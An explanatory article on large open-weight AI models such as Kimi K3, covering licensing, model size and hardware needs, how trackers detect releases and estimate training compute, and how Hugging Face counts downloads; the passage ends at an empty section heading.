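# Tracking and governing the release of large open-weight AI models

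## What an open-weight release is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The developer posts the parameters online as ordinary files, usually on the Hub, Hugging Face's hosting platform and the main public repository for such models. The best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on closed models, whose developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access.

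Open-weight models range from ones that fit on a phone to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was published by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July 2026. Very large models, here meaning those with more than 100 billion parameters, include the open models closest in ability to the best closed ones. Few people who download these very large models own a machine that can run them.

### Weights, training and running

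A language model is a long calculation that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the calculation goes. Weights are technically only the largest group of parameters, but people in the field use the two words interchangeably.

The parameters start out random. During training, the developer's computers run through a huge body of text, compare the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies, puts the main stage of training at about 12.5 trillion tokens of text. Running a model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the parameters. It requires the parameters, a description of how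 they fit together and a program that does the arithmetic, but not the training data or training code. A developer can therefore pass on almost everything produced by training by sharing a set of files.

Whoever holds the files can do several things that a customer of a paid interface cannot. A hospital or a law firm can run the model on its own machines, and its prompts never leave the building. A programmer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change how it behaves. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but the customer never receives the resulting parameters and can only do what the seller allows. The holder of a copy can pass it on, altered or not, within whatever the licence permits. And the copy lasts: a company that sells access can raise the price, swap the model for a newer one or close an account, while a file on a disk stays as it is. (For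 the same reason a developer cannot take a release back.)

### Open weights and open source

Journalists and officials often call these models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long maintained the definition of open-source software, uses the term much more narrowly. Its definition for AI, which InfoQ (2024) reported in November 2024, starts from the freedoms to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To qualify, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release data it has no right to share, but must describe them in full.

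Kimi K3 fails on two counts. First, NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model lists the size of its training data and how Moonshot AI collected them as undisclosed. Second, the licence restricts some commercial uses. Anyone may run, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model, but a business that sells direct access to language models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Most users will never be affected, but these revenue limits are hard to reconcile with a right to use the model "for any purpose".

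Moonshot does not call Kimi K3 open source. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the company consistently writes "open weight". Others did call it open source, including the Beijing government, whose *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) appeared on 18 July, nine days before anyone outside the company could download the model. Many other models also fail to meet the open-source definition, including Meta's Llama models, according to The Decoder.

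The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that without data and code, users inherit the developer's choices and cannot fully audit or adapt a model. The Initiative is an advocate on this question, and its point is stronger for auditing than for adapting. Nobody can check what a model learned from without knowing the data, but people routinely fine-tune and compress models using only the parameters. For questions about who can obtain and alter a powerful model, it matters whether the weights are published, not which licence applies or whether the developer discloses the data.

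### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Nearly all the largest open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead. Most of their parameters sit in many separate blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of these blocks for each token. Such a model's size is therefore described by both its total parameters, which are all those it stores, and its active parameters, which are the smaller share it uses for any one token.

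*Motif 3* has 384 experts in each of its mixture layers and uses eight per token, so 13.2 billion of its 314 billion parameters are active. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, with 104 billion active, and 896 experts, with 16 used per token. The active share of parameters is 3.7 percent, though under 2 percent of the experts are used, because some parts of the model, such as the attention layers that relate tokens to one another, work on every token.

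The design lets a developer add capacity without adding much computation. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from South Korea's state-backed programme that has 256 experts, up from 192 in the previous version. Total capacity grew to 688 billion parameters, while the number of active parameters stayed at 33 billion.

The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic a model requires per token. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six. For *Motif 3*, six times 13.2 billion parameters times 12.5 trillion tokens comes to roughly 10^24 operations. Several laws measure models by this total, which is called training compute and is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Memory use depends instead on the total parameters, because all the experts must be in memory in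 case the next token needs them.

### How much space 2.8 trillion parameters take

Developers have commonly stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. At that precision, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 5.6 trillion bytes, or 5.6 terabytes (TB). Quantisation shrinks the files by rounding every parameter to one of a smaller set of values. With four bits per parameter, there are sixteen possible values and each parameter takes half a byte, so the same model takes up 1.4 TB.

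The 5.6 TB figure is hypothetical for Kimi K3, because Moonshot published the model only in a 4-bit format and adapted it to the rounding during the later stages of training. The published files total 1.56 TB, somewhat more than 4 bits per parameter would take up. They are larger partly because Moonshot left the attention layers, the image-reading part and some other components unrounded, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* profile shows. The 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every group of 32 parameters, which adds about 0.09 TB.

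Others have compressed the model further. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide offers quantised versions, which store the parameters in fewer bits, and reports how often each version's top-ranked next token matches the full model's.

| Form of Kimi K3 | Size | Average bits per parameter | Same first choice as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters at 16 bits (notional) | 5.6 TB | 16 | – |
| All parameters at 4 bits (notional) | 1.4 TB | 4 | – |
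| As published | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 100% |
| Unsloth's "2-bit" version | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% |
| Unsloth's "1-bit" version | 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% |

So the smallest version in the table picks a different first token about one time in five. That is no direct measure of how much worse it does at a task, because many sentences have more than one good next word, but it is a good deal of drift. Size alone does not settle the quality either. Unsloth tested a rival's 619 GB version, slightly larger than its own smallest, and found it far worse at predicting text. (Unsloth was grading a competitor, it should be said.)

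### What it takes to run one

A model has to be held in fast memory, preferably the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), to run at a useful speed. A good laptop has perhaps 32 GB of memory. NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a data-centre machine with eight of the company's best GPUs; it weighs 168 kg and draws 14.5 kilowatts. Its GPU memory is 2.3 TB according to NVIDIA's user guide and 2.1 TB according to the product page. Kimi K3 fits by either figure, with some room left for the working memory each conversation needs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for running models, says it "can barely fit". The team gives a minimum of 16 GPUs for the slightly older B200. The model would need three DGX B300s at 16 bits per parameter.

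Those are minimums for running the model at all. vLLM's *Kimi K3* set-up guide recommends several machines for real traffic, and SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors.

Older equipment can run the model with some effort. On the discussion page of Moonshot AI's repository, one user described running it on 16 H200 GPUs in two linked machines. The first program he tried ran out of memory because of a loading fault. The second worked, but took 13 minutes to start and produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request. That is fast enough to read as the text appears, but slow for a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

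Even compressed copies of the model need more memory than most machines have. Unsloth's smallest version needs 610 GB. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, another set of compressed copies on Hugging Face, starts at about 540 GB, which its makers warn is still more than the 512 GB limit of all but the biggest machines. With less memory, the program can still read parameters from disk as it needs them, but it runs much more slowly. Downloading the published files, which total 1.56 TB, takes about a day and a half over a 100-megabit home connection.

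Few people who download such a model, then, can run it on their own equipment, but they can rent the hardware. Hyperstack, a cloud company that benefits from demand for rented GPUs, reported running Kimi K3 on 32 H100 GPUs for $64 an hour, at the discounted rate for capacity that the seller can take back. A month of continuous use would cost about $46,000 at that rate, but an afternoon would cost a few hundred dollars. The hardware requirement is therefore a much greater barrier to casual users than to anyone with a modest budget and some skill.

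### From the developer to the user

Because of these demands, most people who use a very large open-weight model get it through a third party. Kimi K3 passed through several intermediaries within days.

Moonshot opened the model to paying customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It uploaded them as 96 files of about 16 GB each to a repository on the Hub. A repository is the page and file store for one model. Moonshot could have made it a gated repository, where users must accept terms or get approval before they can download anything.

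The files are useless without software that can read them. Kimi K3's design broke many assumptions in existing programs, so their developers started work before the release. Two rival programs, vLLM and SGLang, supported the model on the day it came out. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes SGLang's joint work with Moonshot and NVIDIA, and also covers Miles, a program for training the model further. The company Inferact trained and published a small helper model that drafts tokens for Kimi K3 to check. In vLLM's tests, the helper raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

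Other people then convert and compress the model. Unsloth converted it to GGUF, a file format for llama.cpp, which is a program that runs models on ordinary processors and Macs as well as on GPUs. Each such copy is a derivative, meaning any model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or conversion. A derivative usually sits in its own repository under a different owner's name.

Inference providers run the model on their servers and sell access to it. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The revenue clause in Moonshot's licence is aimed at the larger providers.

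End users who reach an open-weight model through a chat window or coding tool may not know which model they are using. They can switch to another provider, but otherwise have little of the freedom that open weights are meant to give. Their prompts go to someone else's server, and the provider decides which version to run and for how long.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Publishing weights was ordinary academic practice until February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. The company released the model in stages, starting with a small version and watching for misuse, and published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model that November. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The full GPT-2 takes 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and Kimi K3 has nearly two thousand times as many parameters.

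Meta tried a different restriction in February 2023. It gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files for anyone to download. Within days the first version of llama.cpp ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop at 4 bits per parameter, and many hobbyists were soon fine-tuning the models. That July Meta published its successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

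For a time, open models trailed well behind closed ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, narrowed the gap in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding tests. R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active, and its licence has almost no conditions. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, which it made by training existing open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba on R1's output.

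Moonshot's models reached a trillion parameters in July 2025 with Kimi K2. Willison (2025) relayed a developer's report that a 4-bit copy ran on two Mac desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. By 2026, models of this size were appearing every few months. Moonshot followed Kimi K2.6 with K2.7 Code, released on 12 June according to Lushbinary's *Self-Host Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026), and released K3 about six weeks later. K3 is so much larger that it undid much of what compression had gained for people running models on their own machines. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* guide lists K2.6 at 610 GB at full precision, and the most compressed version of K3 that Unsloth offers is barely smaller.

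## Finding new releases and measuring their size

Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for more than a week before publishing the weights, so anyone interested knew what to look for and where. Most models appear on the Hub without advance notice. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year report, says the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. That is an increase of about 2,500 a day, and very few of these repositories contain a new very large model.

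### How a tracker notices a release

The Hub has a public programming interface (API) that returns the data behind its web pages in a form that scripts can read. A tracker polls the API, perhaps every few minutes or once a day, for the newest repositories and queues those whose names are not already on file. Watching only the accounts of known developers takes little effort and catches most of the important releases, but it misses new developers, so a thorough tracker also scans all new repositories and keeps those with large enough models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes a scraper that has recorded public metadata for every model on the Hub daily since July 2025.

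For each candidate, the script then fetches the configuration file, the list of weight files, the model card (the developer's documentation page), the licence and the base-model tag, which names the model the candidate was made from. How far a tracker can trust each item depends largely on who supplies it.

| Item | Who supplies it | Use to a tracker | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation date, file names, sizes and checksums | The Hub, automatically | Shows whether weights are present | The date can precede publication |
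| Headers of the weight files | The publisher's software | Parameter count and precision | Packed 4-bit values throw off the count |
| config.json | The publisher | Number of layers and experts | Rarely wrong, but gives no totals |
| Licence tag | The publisher | Sorts models by terms of use | Custom terms appear only as "other" |
| Base-model tag | The publisher | Links a copy to its parent | Often missing |
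| Model card | The publisher | Active parameters, training tokens | Developers choose what to include |

Errors in config.json are uncommon because other people's programs read it to run the model, and a wrong number of layers would stop the model from loading. But the model still runs if its publisher doesn't name the base model or picks the wrong licence. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the Hub's download history, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid annotators $25 an hour to fill such gaps by hand for 2,875 of the most downloaded models.

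Licence labels also become inaccurate as people repeat them. Assodigitale's *Laguna S2.1, Inkling e Kimi K3 rilanciano i modelli open*, an Italian news summary, calls Kimi K3's licence non-commercial, while AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) calls it a modified MIT licence with conditions for large deployments. The second is much more accurate, since most businesses may use the model freely. A tracker should therefore save a copy of the licence text, also because the developer can change it later.

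Dating a release is harder than it looks. A developer can create a repository, keep it private for weeks while uploading files, and then make it public, but the Hub's creation date does not move. The tracker's own record of when the files first became visible is better evidence. (Older repositories have a different problem. The Hub began storing creation dates in March 2022 and gave everything older the same date, so a ranking by year can make a model from 2019 look three years younger.)

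The tracker has to wait to record a release until the weight files are available and, for a model split into dozens of files, until the set is complete. Developers sometimes announce a model and promise to release the weights later, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category for these models. A developer may also open a repository containing only a model card.

### Telling an original from a copy

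Most new repositories contain derivatives. The base-model tag can be used to filter them out, and Lambert and Brand use it to link fine-tuned models to their parents. However, a tagged model and its parent may come from the same developer, because developers often publish a raw "base" model and a chat version trained from it, and correctly tag the chat version as derived from the base. A missing tag is even weaker evidence of a model's origin.

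A tracker can combine the tag with other evidence. For each large file, the Hub computes a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Two repositories with matching checksums hold identical weights, whatever their names. Compression and fine-tuning change the checksums but usually don't change the number of layers, the width or the number of experts. A new repository whose configuration matches a known model's is therefore probably a derivative. A model with an unfamiliar design is probably an original if it was published from the developer's own account with a technical report.

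The account name alone often shows whether an upload is a developer's own release or someone else's conversion. The AI Wire reports that of 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to the GGUF format, Qwen itself published 54. Chip companies are harder to classify. AMD and NVIDIA each published more than 200 new models in 2026, more than anyone else, and many of these are other developers' models adapted to their chips. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("Over the past 7 months, American open-source models have been 'copying homework' from China", 2026) notes that AMD uploaded many very large conversions but trained no original model of that size. NVIDIA uploaded very large conversions and also trained original models of that size.

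Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) shows how much this sorting removes. Its tracker used the Hub's API to cover 16 June to 14 July and kept fifteen notable releases, each represented by its main repository. At the year's average rate, the Hub would have gained around 70,000 repositories in that time. Choosing the notable releases still took editorial judgment, because a new model has no downloads to rank it by. Longpre and colleagues drop every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which is sensible for studying past use but would exclude models that have just been released.

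### Reading the size from the weight files

Most developers now publish weights in a format called safetensors. Each file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists the name, dimensions and precision of every block of numbers in the file. A program can count the model's parameters without downloading the weights themselves. It reads the header of each file, multiplies the dimensions of each block and adds up the results across all the files. The Hub does this itself and publishes the total.

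The result can still differ from the developer's figure. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but its files hold 685 billion because they include a 14-billion-parameter module for predicting several tokens at once. Other discrepancies have no published explanation. Hugging Face's four-week tracker lists Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, at 952 billion parameters, while Assodigitale, summarising a round-up by the newsletter Interconnects, gives 975 billion. For Tencent's Hy3, the same two sources give 299 billion and 295 billion. Differences of one to three percent hardly matter in practice, but they can reorder a ranking, so a tracker should record which figure it used.

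Compressed models cause larger errors in parameter counts. Some 4-bit formats pack two parameters into each byte, and others pack eight into one 32-bit number. A program that counts stored numbers without unpacking them will report half or an eighth of the true total.

Many older repositories don't use safetensors at all, and for these the file size is the best clue. The relation is simple:

parameters ≈ file size in bytes ÷ bytes per parameter

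Dividing a model's file size by the number of bytes per parameter gives its parameter count, but the number of bytes per parameter is often unknown. A 16 GB file could hold 4 billion parameters at 32 bits each, 8 billion at 16 bits or 32 billion at 4 bits. Longpre and colleagues estimated the relation between file size and parameter count from models of known size. They used RANSAC, which fits lines to many small random samples, keeps the line that fits the most data points and ignores outliers, here models with unusual designs or compression. The line explained 86 percent of the variation when they tested it (R² = 0.86), and it raised the share of models with a known or estimated size from 23.6 percent to 98 percent.

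Estimating parameter count from file size is good enough for a trend across 851,000 models, but it can be badly wrong for a single model, particularly one of the newest and largest. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would hold 780 billion parameters, well under a third of the real number. Bonsai-27B, one of the fifteen releases in Hugging Face's tracker, stores 27 billion parameters in 3.9 GB, at just over one bit each, so the same assumption would give about 2 billion.

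If the model card omits the number of active parameters, a tracker can work it out from config.json, since neither the headers nor the file size gives it. DeepSeek-V3's config.json lists 61 layers, all but the first three with 256 selectable experts. Each expert consists of three 7,168 by 2,048 matrices, which hold 44 million parameters in total. Multiplying by 256 experts and 58 layers gives 654 billion, nearly all of the model's parameters. But each token uses only eight of those experts per layer, plus one more that every token uses, which makes 23 billion. Attention, the first three layers and the vocabulary tables bring the total to about 37 billion, which matches the figure DeepSeek reports.

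The calculation requires knowing the model's design. Sebastian Raschka, who writes detailed comparisons of model architectures, shows that only 48 of the 108 layers in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra contain experts. Applying the DeepSeek formula to every layer would more than double the experts' calculated contribution. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card, but AI Central puts the number at "roughly 50 billion". Any estimate of computation based on that figure would be too low by about half.

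### From size to training compute

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per active parameter for each token, can be written as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from the way training works. To predict a token, the computer performs one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, four more operations. The formula leaves out some of the work in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text, but this is usually a small share.

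DeepSeek-V3's technical report, published in December 2024, lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
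| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Meta reports the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25, in its paper. Llama has three fifths as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but took 11.5 times as much computation to train, so ranking the two by total parameters reverses their order by training compute.

GPU time offers an independent check. DeepSeek reports 2.66 million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips for the main stage of training, and Meta's model card lists 30.8 million hours on H100s, which have the same peak speed but faster links between chips. The ratio is 11.6, which is closer to the earlier estimate than one should generally expect, because developers differ in how well they keep their chips busy. Still, the agreement makes a large error in either token count unlikely.

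### When the inputs are missing

Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it trained Kimi K3 on, so the formula can only give its training compute for an assumed number of tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, every trillion tokens adds about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The same amount would put K3 at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and slightly more than 16 trillion would take it past 10^25, the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would be surprising if Moonshot had used so little data for its largest model, so K3 probably exceeds that level, but this conclusion rests on a guess about the number of tokens.

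Published token counts can also understate the computation used in training. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. Counting only those tokens would miss roughly half the computation that produced K2.5's parameters. Trackers should also count a token each time it is processed, because developers often train on their best data several times.

Reinforcement learning adds computation that D does not cover. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from them takes about six, but developers seldom publish how many tokens were involved. This omission used to make little difference to the total. DeepSeek reports 5,000 GPU hours for everything after V3's main training and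 its extension to longer texts, or about 0.2 percent of the total. A year later, in its report on V3.2, the company said it had spent more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training on this later stage.

When a model is trained on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, the formula counts the computation used to train on that text but not the computation used to write it or to train the model that wrote it. For example, Empero trained Qwythos-9B, another entry in Hugging Face's four-week tracker, on 500 million tokens of output from Anthropic's Claude models. The entry credits this with a gain of 34 points on a standard test of knowledge. By the formula, the extra training of this 9-billion-parameter model took about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3 took.

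More disclosure would solve some of this, but the trend is poor. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the description of training data that the open-source definition requires. Some developers at least publish the total number of training tokens. Where they don't, an estimate can start from an assumed efficiency, the number of chips and the training time, but developers often withhold the last two as well. In that case, the people maintaining a tracker should give a range or leave the field empty.

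### The largest releases of 2026

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), published on 14 August, compares the largest open-weight releases from China and the United States month by month. According to an article about the report in 华尔街见闻, the largest Chinese release each month from January to July had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest of these was Kimi K3, whose size Moonshot rounds to 2.8 trillion. In five of the seven months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The article names two exceptions, Nemotron 3 Ultra with 561 billion and Inkling with 952 billion.

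There should probably be a third. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates the release of Trinity Large, by the American start-up Arcee AI, to 27 January. Arcee AI describes the model as having about 400 billion parameters, and the article itself mentions it among the American originals above 100 billion. Either the count of five months is one too high or Hugging Face classified the model differently. The gap between the two countries is wide either way.

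Restricting the count to original models matters a great deal, because most American releases above 100 billion parameters in those months were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. A tracker that didn't separate these from original models would list AMD as the developer of some of the largest models in the world.

Among Chinese companies, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, while Alibaba and Tencent publish models across the whole range of sizes, The AI Wire reports. A company can now start with large models because others quickly compress them for smaller machines.

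The largest open-weight models have grown quickly. In Willison's list of July 2025 releases, the largest was Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, both reached 1.6 trillion, and then Kimi K3 reached nearly three times K2's size. However, Google had already put a model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, the research model Switch-C, on the Hub in 2022. Switch-C sends each token to just one expert per layer, and far smaller models soon outperformed it.

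### What the curated lists leave out

Automatic detection produces so many candidates that most people rely on a list somebody has pruned. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models, tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Lambert and Brand exclude image generators, embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search) and other systems that don't write text, because small specialised models would otherwise dominate the figures. The data come from the Hub, so they omit models published only on other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

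The ATOM list sorts models by total parameters, and its top class starts at 250 billion, so a 314-billion-parameter model falls in the same class as one nine times its size. The list also assigns developers to the United States, China or Europe according to their headquarters. It has no category for South Korea, although Motif 3 and the 688-billion-parameter A.X K2 both come from there.

Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* is a broader index, compiled from regular round-ups of new releases. In early September 2026 it had 817 models from 270 organisations, including image models. It gives each model's licence, release date and usually its size. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open models at the time, was first listed without a size. Lambert and Brand write both the round-ups and the ATOM report, so the two lists are not independent judgements of which models matter.

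Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, keeps a database of open and closed models that records whether each model's weights are available. It is the most useful of the three for training compute, because Epoch's staff estimate compute from papers, hardware and other evidence and grade their confidence in each estimate. Epoch selects models for their technical importance, use or scale, so the database omits most derivatives, including compressed copies that many people run. The compute field can be blank when a developer has disclosed too little, so a search for models above a compute threshold can miss models that exceed it.

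## How Hugging Face counts a download

A model's files show how large it is but not how many people use it, so people usually turn to the Hub's download figures to estimate usage. These figures count web requests for particular files, most of them small. In early June 2026 the all-time total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, was about 6.7 million, though far fewer people than that have the hardware to run such a model.

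### From the request to the number

A program fetches the contents of a file on the Hub by sending a GET request to the file's web address. A HEAD request to the same address returns only a description of the file, including its size and a code for its current version. Programs use HEAD requests to check whether their saved copy is up to date.

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub counts only requests for certain "query files". The default query file is config.json, and the Hub also recognises config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml. Every GET or HEAD request for a query file adds one to the count. If the Hub counted requests for every file, the result would depend on how a developer had split up the model. Kimi K3's weights come in 96 files, so one person fetching the whole repository would count as about a hundred downloads. Hugging Face's servers do the counting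 as they deliver the files, so the user's computer sends nothing extra.

Hugging Face's documentation has described this rule since at least October 2024, and a forum user's June 2026 summary of the documentation describes the same rule. It is much narrower than a count of all requests for a model's files. By default, a request for one of Kimi K3's 96 weight files does not count as a download.

In another respect the rule is very loose. A HEAD request counts as a download even though it transfers no file contents. So does a script's request for config.json to find out how many layers a model has, even if the script never downloads the weights. Trackers of new releases make such requests, and one that fetched the file again every day for 1,500 models would add 45,000 counted downloads a month.

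### Exceptions for particular libraries

Here, a library is the software that loads a model. Libraries need different files, so each library's developers can propose their own rule for counting downloads, which Hugging Face keeps in public code. For NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building models, the Hub counts downloads of any file ending in .nemo.

The Hub makes a broader exception for GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads, and counts requests for every GGUF file. A GGUF file can contain everything needed to run a model, and many programs can read it, so there is no small companion file to count. Hugging Face concedes that this overcounts downloads when someone clones a whole repository, but argues that most people download a single file.

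Counting each GGUF file as a separate download is reasonable for small models but works less well for very large ones. The smallest version of Kimi K3 that Unsloth offers is 594 GB. If Unsloth kept every file below 50 GB, the limit for an ordinary download in some versions of Hugging Face's own software, that version would need at least twelve files. Downloading it once would then count as at least twelve downloads, while downloading the much larger original would count as one or two. Download counts for GGUF conversions and original models are therefore on different scales, and the mismatch grows with model size.

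The Hub applies a special filter to repositories for Diffusers, a library for image generators. These repositories usually keep several component models in subfolders, with an index file called model_index.json in the top folder. The Hub counts requests for the index, which the library reads, and for weight files in the top folder, which users of other programs often download by hand. It ignores weight files in the subfolders because each use of the library would otherwise count several times.

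These rules depend on how the publisher labels the repository, and a wrong label can stop the count. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the publisher of two embedding models reported that their counts had stayed at zero for months. Both repositories contained config.json, and the publisher's loading script fetched it. Hugging Face's support staff helped trace the problem to the tag "colpali", and the counts appeared once the publisher removed it. Most likely, the tag made the Hub look for a different query file, though the publisher did not say so.

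### Loading a model that is already on the disk

Programs that use the Hub normally keep a local copy of the files they fetch, called a cache. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, a file is not downloaded again unless it has changed. This might suggest that only the first use of a model on each machine counts, and one reply in the forum thread about the two embedding models says so.

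Loading a model that is already cached can still count as a download, at least with versions of Hugging Face's Python client before 1.0. *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that when a program requests a file by the model's name, the client first sends a HEAD request to learn the current version. If the cached copy matches, the client uses it and transfers nothing more. But the server has already received the HEAD request, and the Hub counts that request as a download if the file is config.json.

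The client skips the check if the user switches on offline mode, tells the program to use local files only, or requests an exact version by its full 40-character commit hash. The hash identifies a fixed state of the repository, so there is nothing to check. Most introductory examples use only the model's name, which means "the latest version".

When a client downloads config.json for the first time, it sends a HEAD request and then a GET request. On a literal reading of the documentation, these count as two downloads. Hugging Face does not explain whether it merges them.

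The client's behaviour also affects many people who don't use it directly, because other packages depend on it. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* lists transformers (the most common library for language models), diffusers and vLLM among them.

Version 1.22.0 of Hugging Face's client, released in July 2026, changed part of this. The release notes, *pypi huggingface-hub 1.22.0*, describe a saved list of each repository's files. When a program requests a whole repository that it already has, the client now makes one call to find the latest commit hash instead of sending a request for every file. That call does not go to config.json, so under the written rule it should not count as a download. The client also skips the HEAD request for individual files stored in Xet, Hugging Face's newer storage system. It presumably still sends one when a program requests only config.json from a repository that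 stores that file outside Xet.

So a software update can lower a model's count with no change in how many people use it. The effect will be gradual, because many machines run old versions for a long time. In the quarter to May 2026, the most downloaded version of the client was still 0.36.2, with 14.7 percent of downloads, according to pepy.tech's *huggingface hub* page. (Those figures include automated installations too, so they are no better a guide to the number of people.)

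### Four cases

The table applies the written rule to four kinds of use over 30 days. An entry of "1 or 2" means it is unclear whether the Hub counts the HEAD and GET requests of a first download as one download or two.

| Use | What actually happens | Counted downloads |
|---|---|---|
| An automated test loads a cached model by name 200 times a day | One copy, no new users | About 6,000 |
| A company copies Kimi K3 once and serves five million people | One copy, five million users | 1 or 2 |
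| A user clones a repository with 12 GGUF files | One user, who may need only one file | At least 12 |
| A user fetches only the weight file | One copy | 0 |

Software companies run automated tests whenever a programmer changes the code, so 200 loads a day, or 6,000 in 30 days, is not unusual. Many of these tests start on a blank machine with no cache, so every load sends both a HEAD and a GET request, and the total could reach 12,000 downloads. If the same team pinned the model to a full commit hash and kept the cache, those 6,000 loads would register as one or two downloads.

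The company's count depends just as much on its set-up. Downloading 1.56 TB is slow, so a company with many servers has good reason to copy Kimi K3 to its own storage once and load it from there, which sends no request to the Hub. If it instead ran 50 servers that each loaded the model by its Hub name once a day, it would register about 1,500 downloads a month while serving the same five million people.

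Whether the Hub counts a user who downloads only the weights depends on the library's rule. In another forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reported that downloads through a direct link or the Python client were not counted. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml, unrelated to the model, and the Hub counted requests for that file. Some libraries avoid the problem by registering the weight files as query files. This works well when a model has one weight file, but under the same rule, the Hub would count one full download of Kimi K3 as 96.

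Hugging Face's own services have also added to download counts. In an old thread titled *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak described a private model that had 11 downloads even though its owner had only looked at it on the website. Someone replied to confirm that the service for trying out models on their pages raised the counter, and promised to see whether those loads could be excluded.

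In *Report*, llama-anon pointed to 758 million downloads in one month for a model in MIT's account and asked whether the counter was broken. That is an average of nearly 300 requests a second. Either automated loading on a huge scale or a fault in the counter could produce such a figure, and there is no way to tell which from the public number.

### Thirty days, all time and datasets

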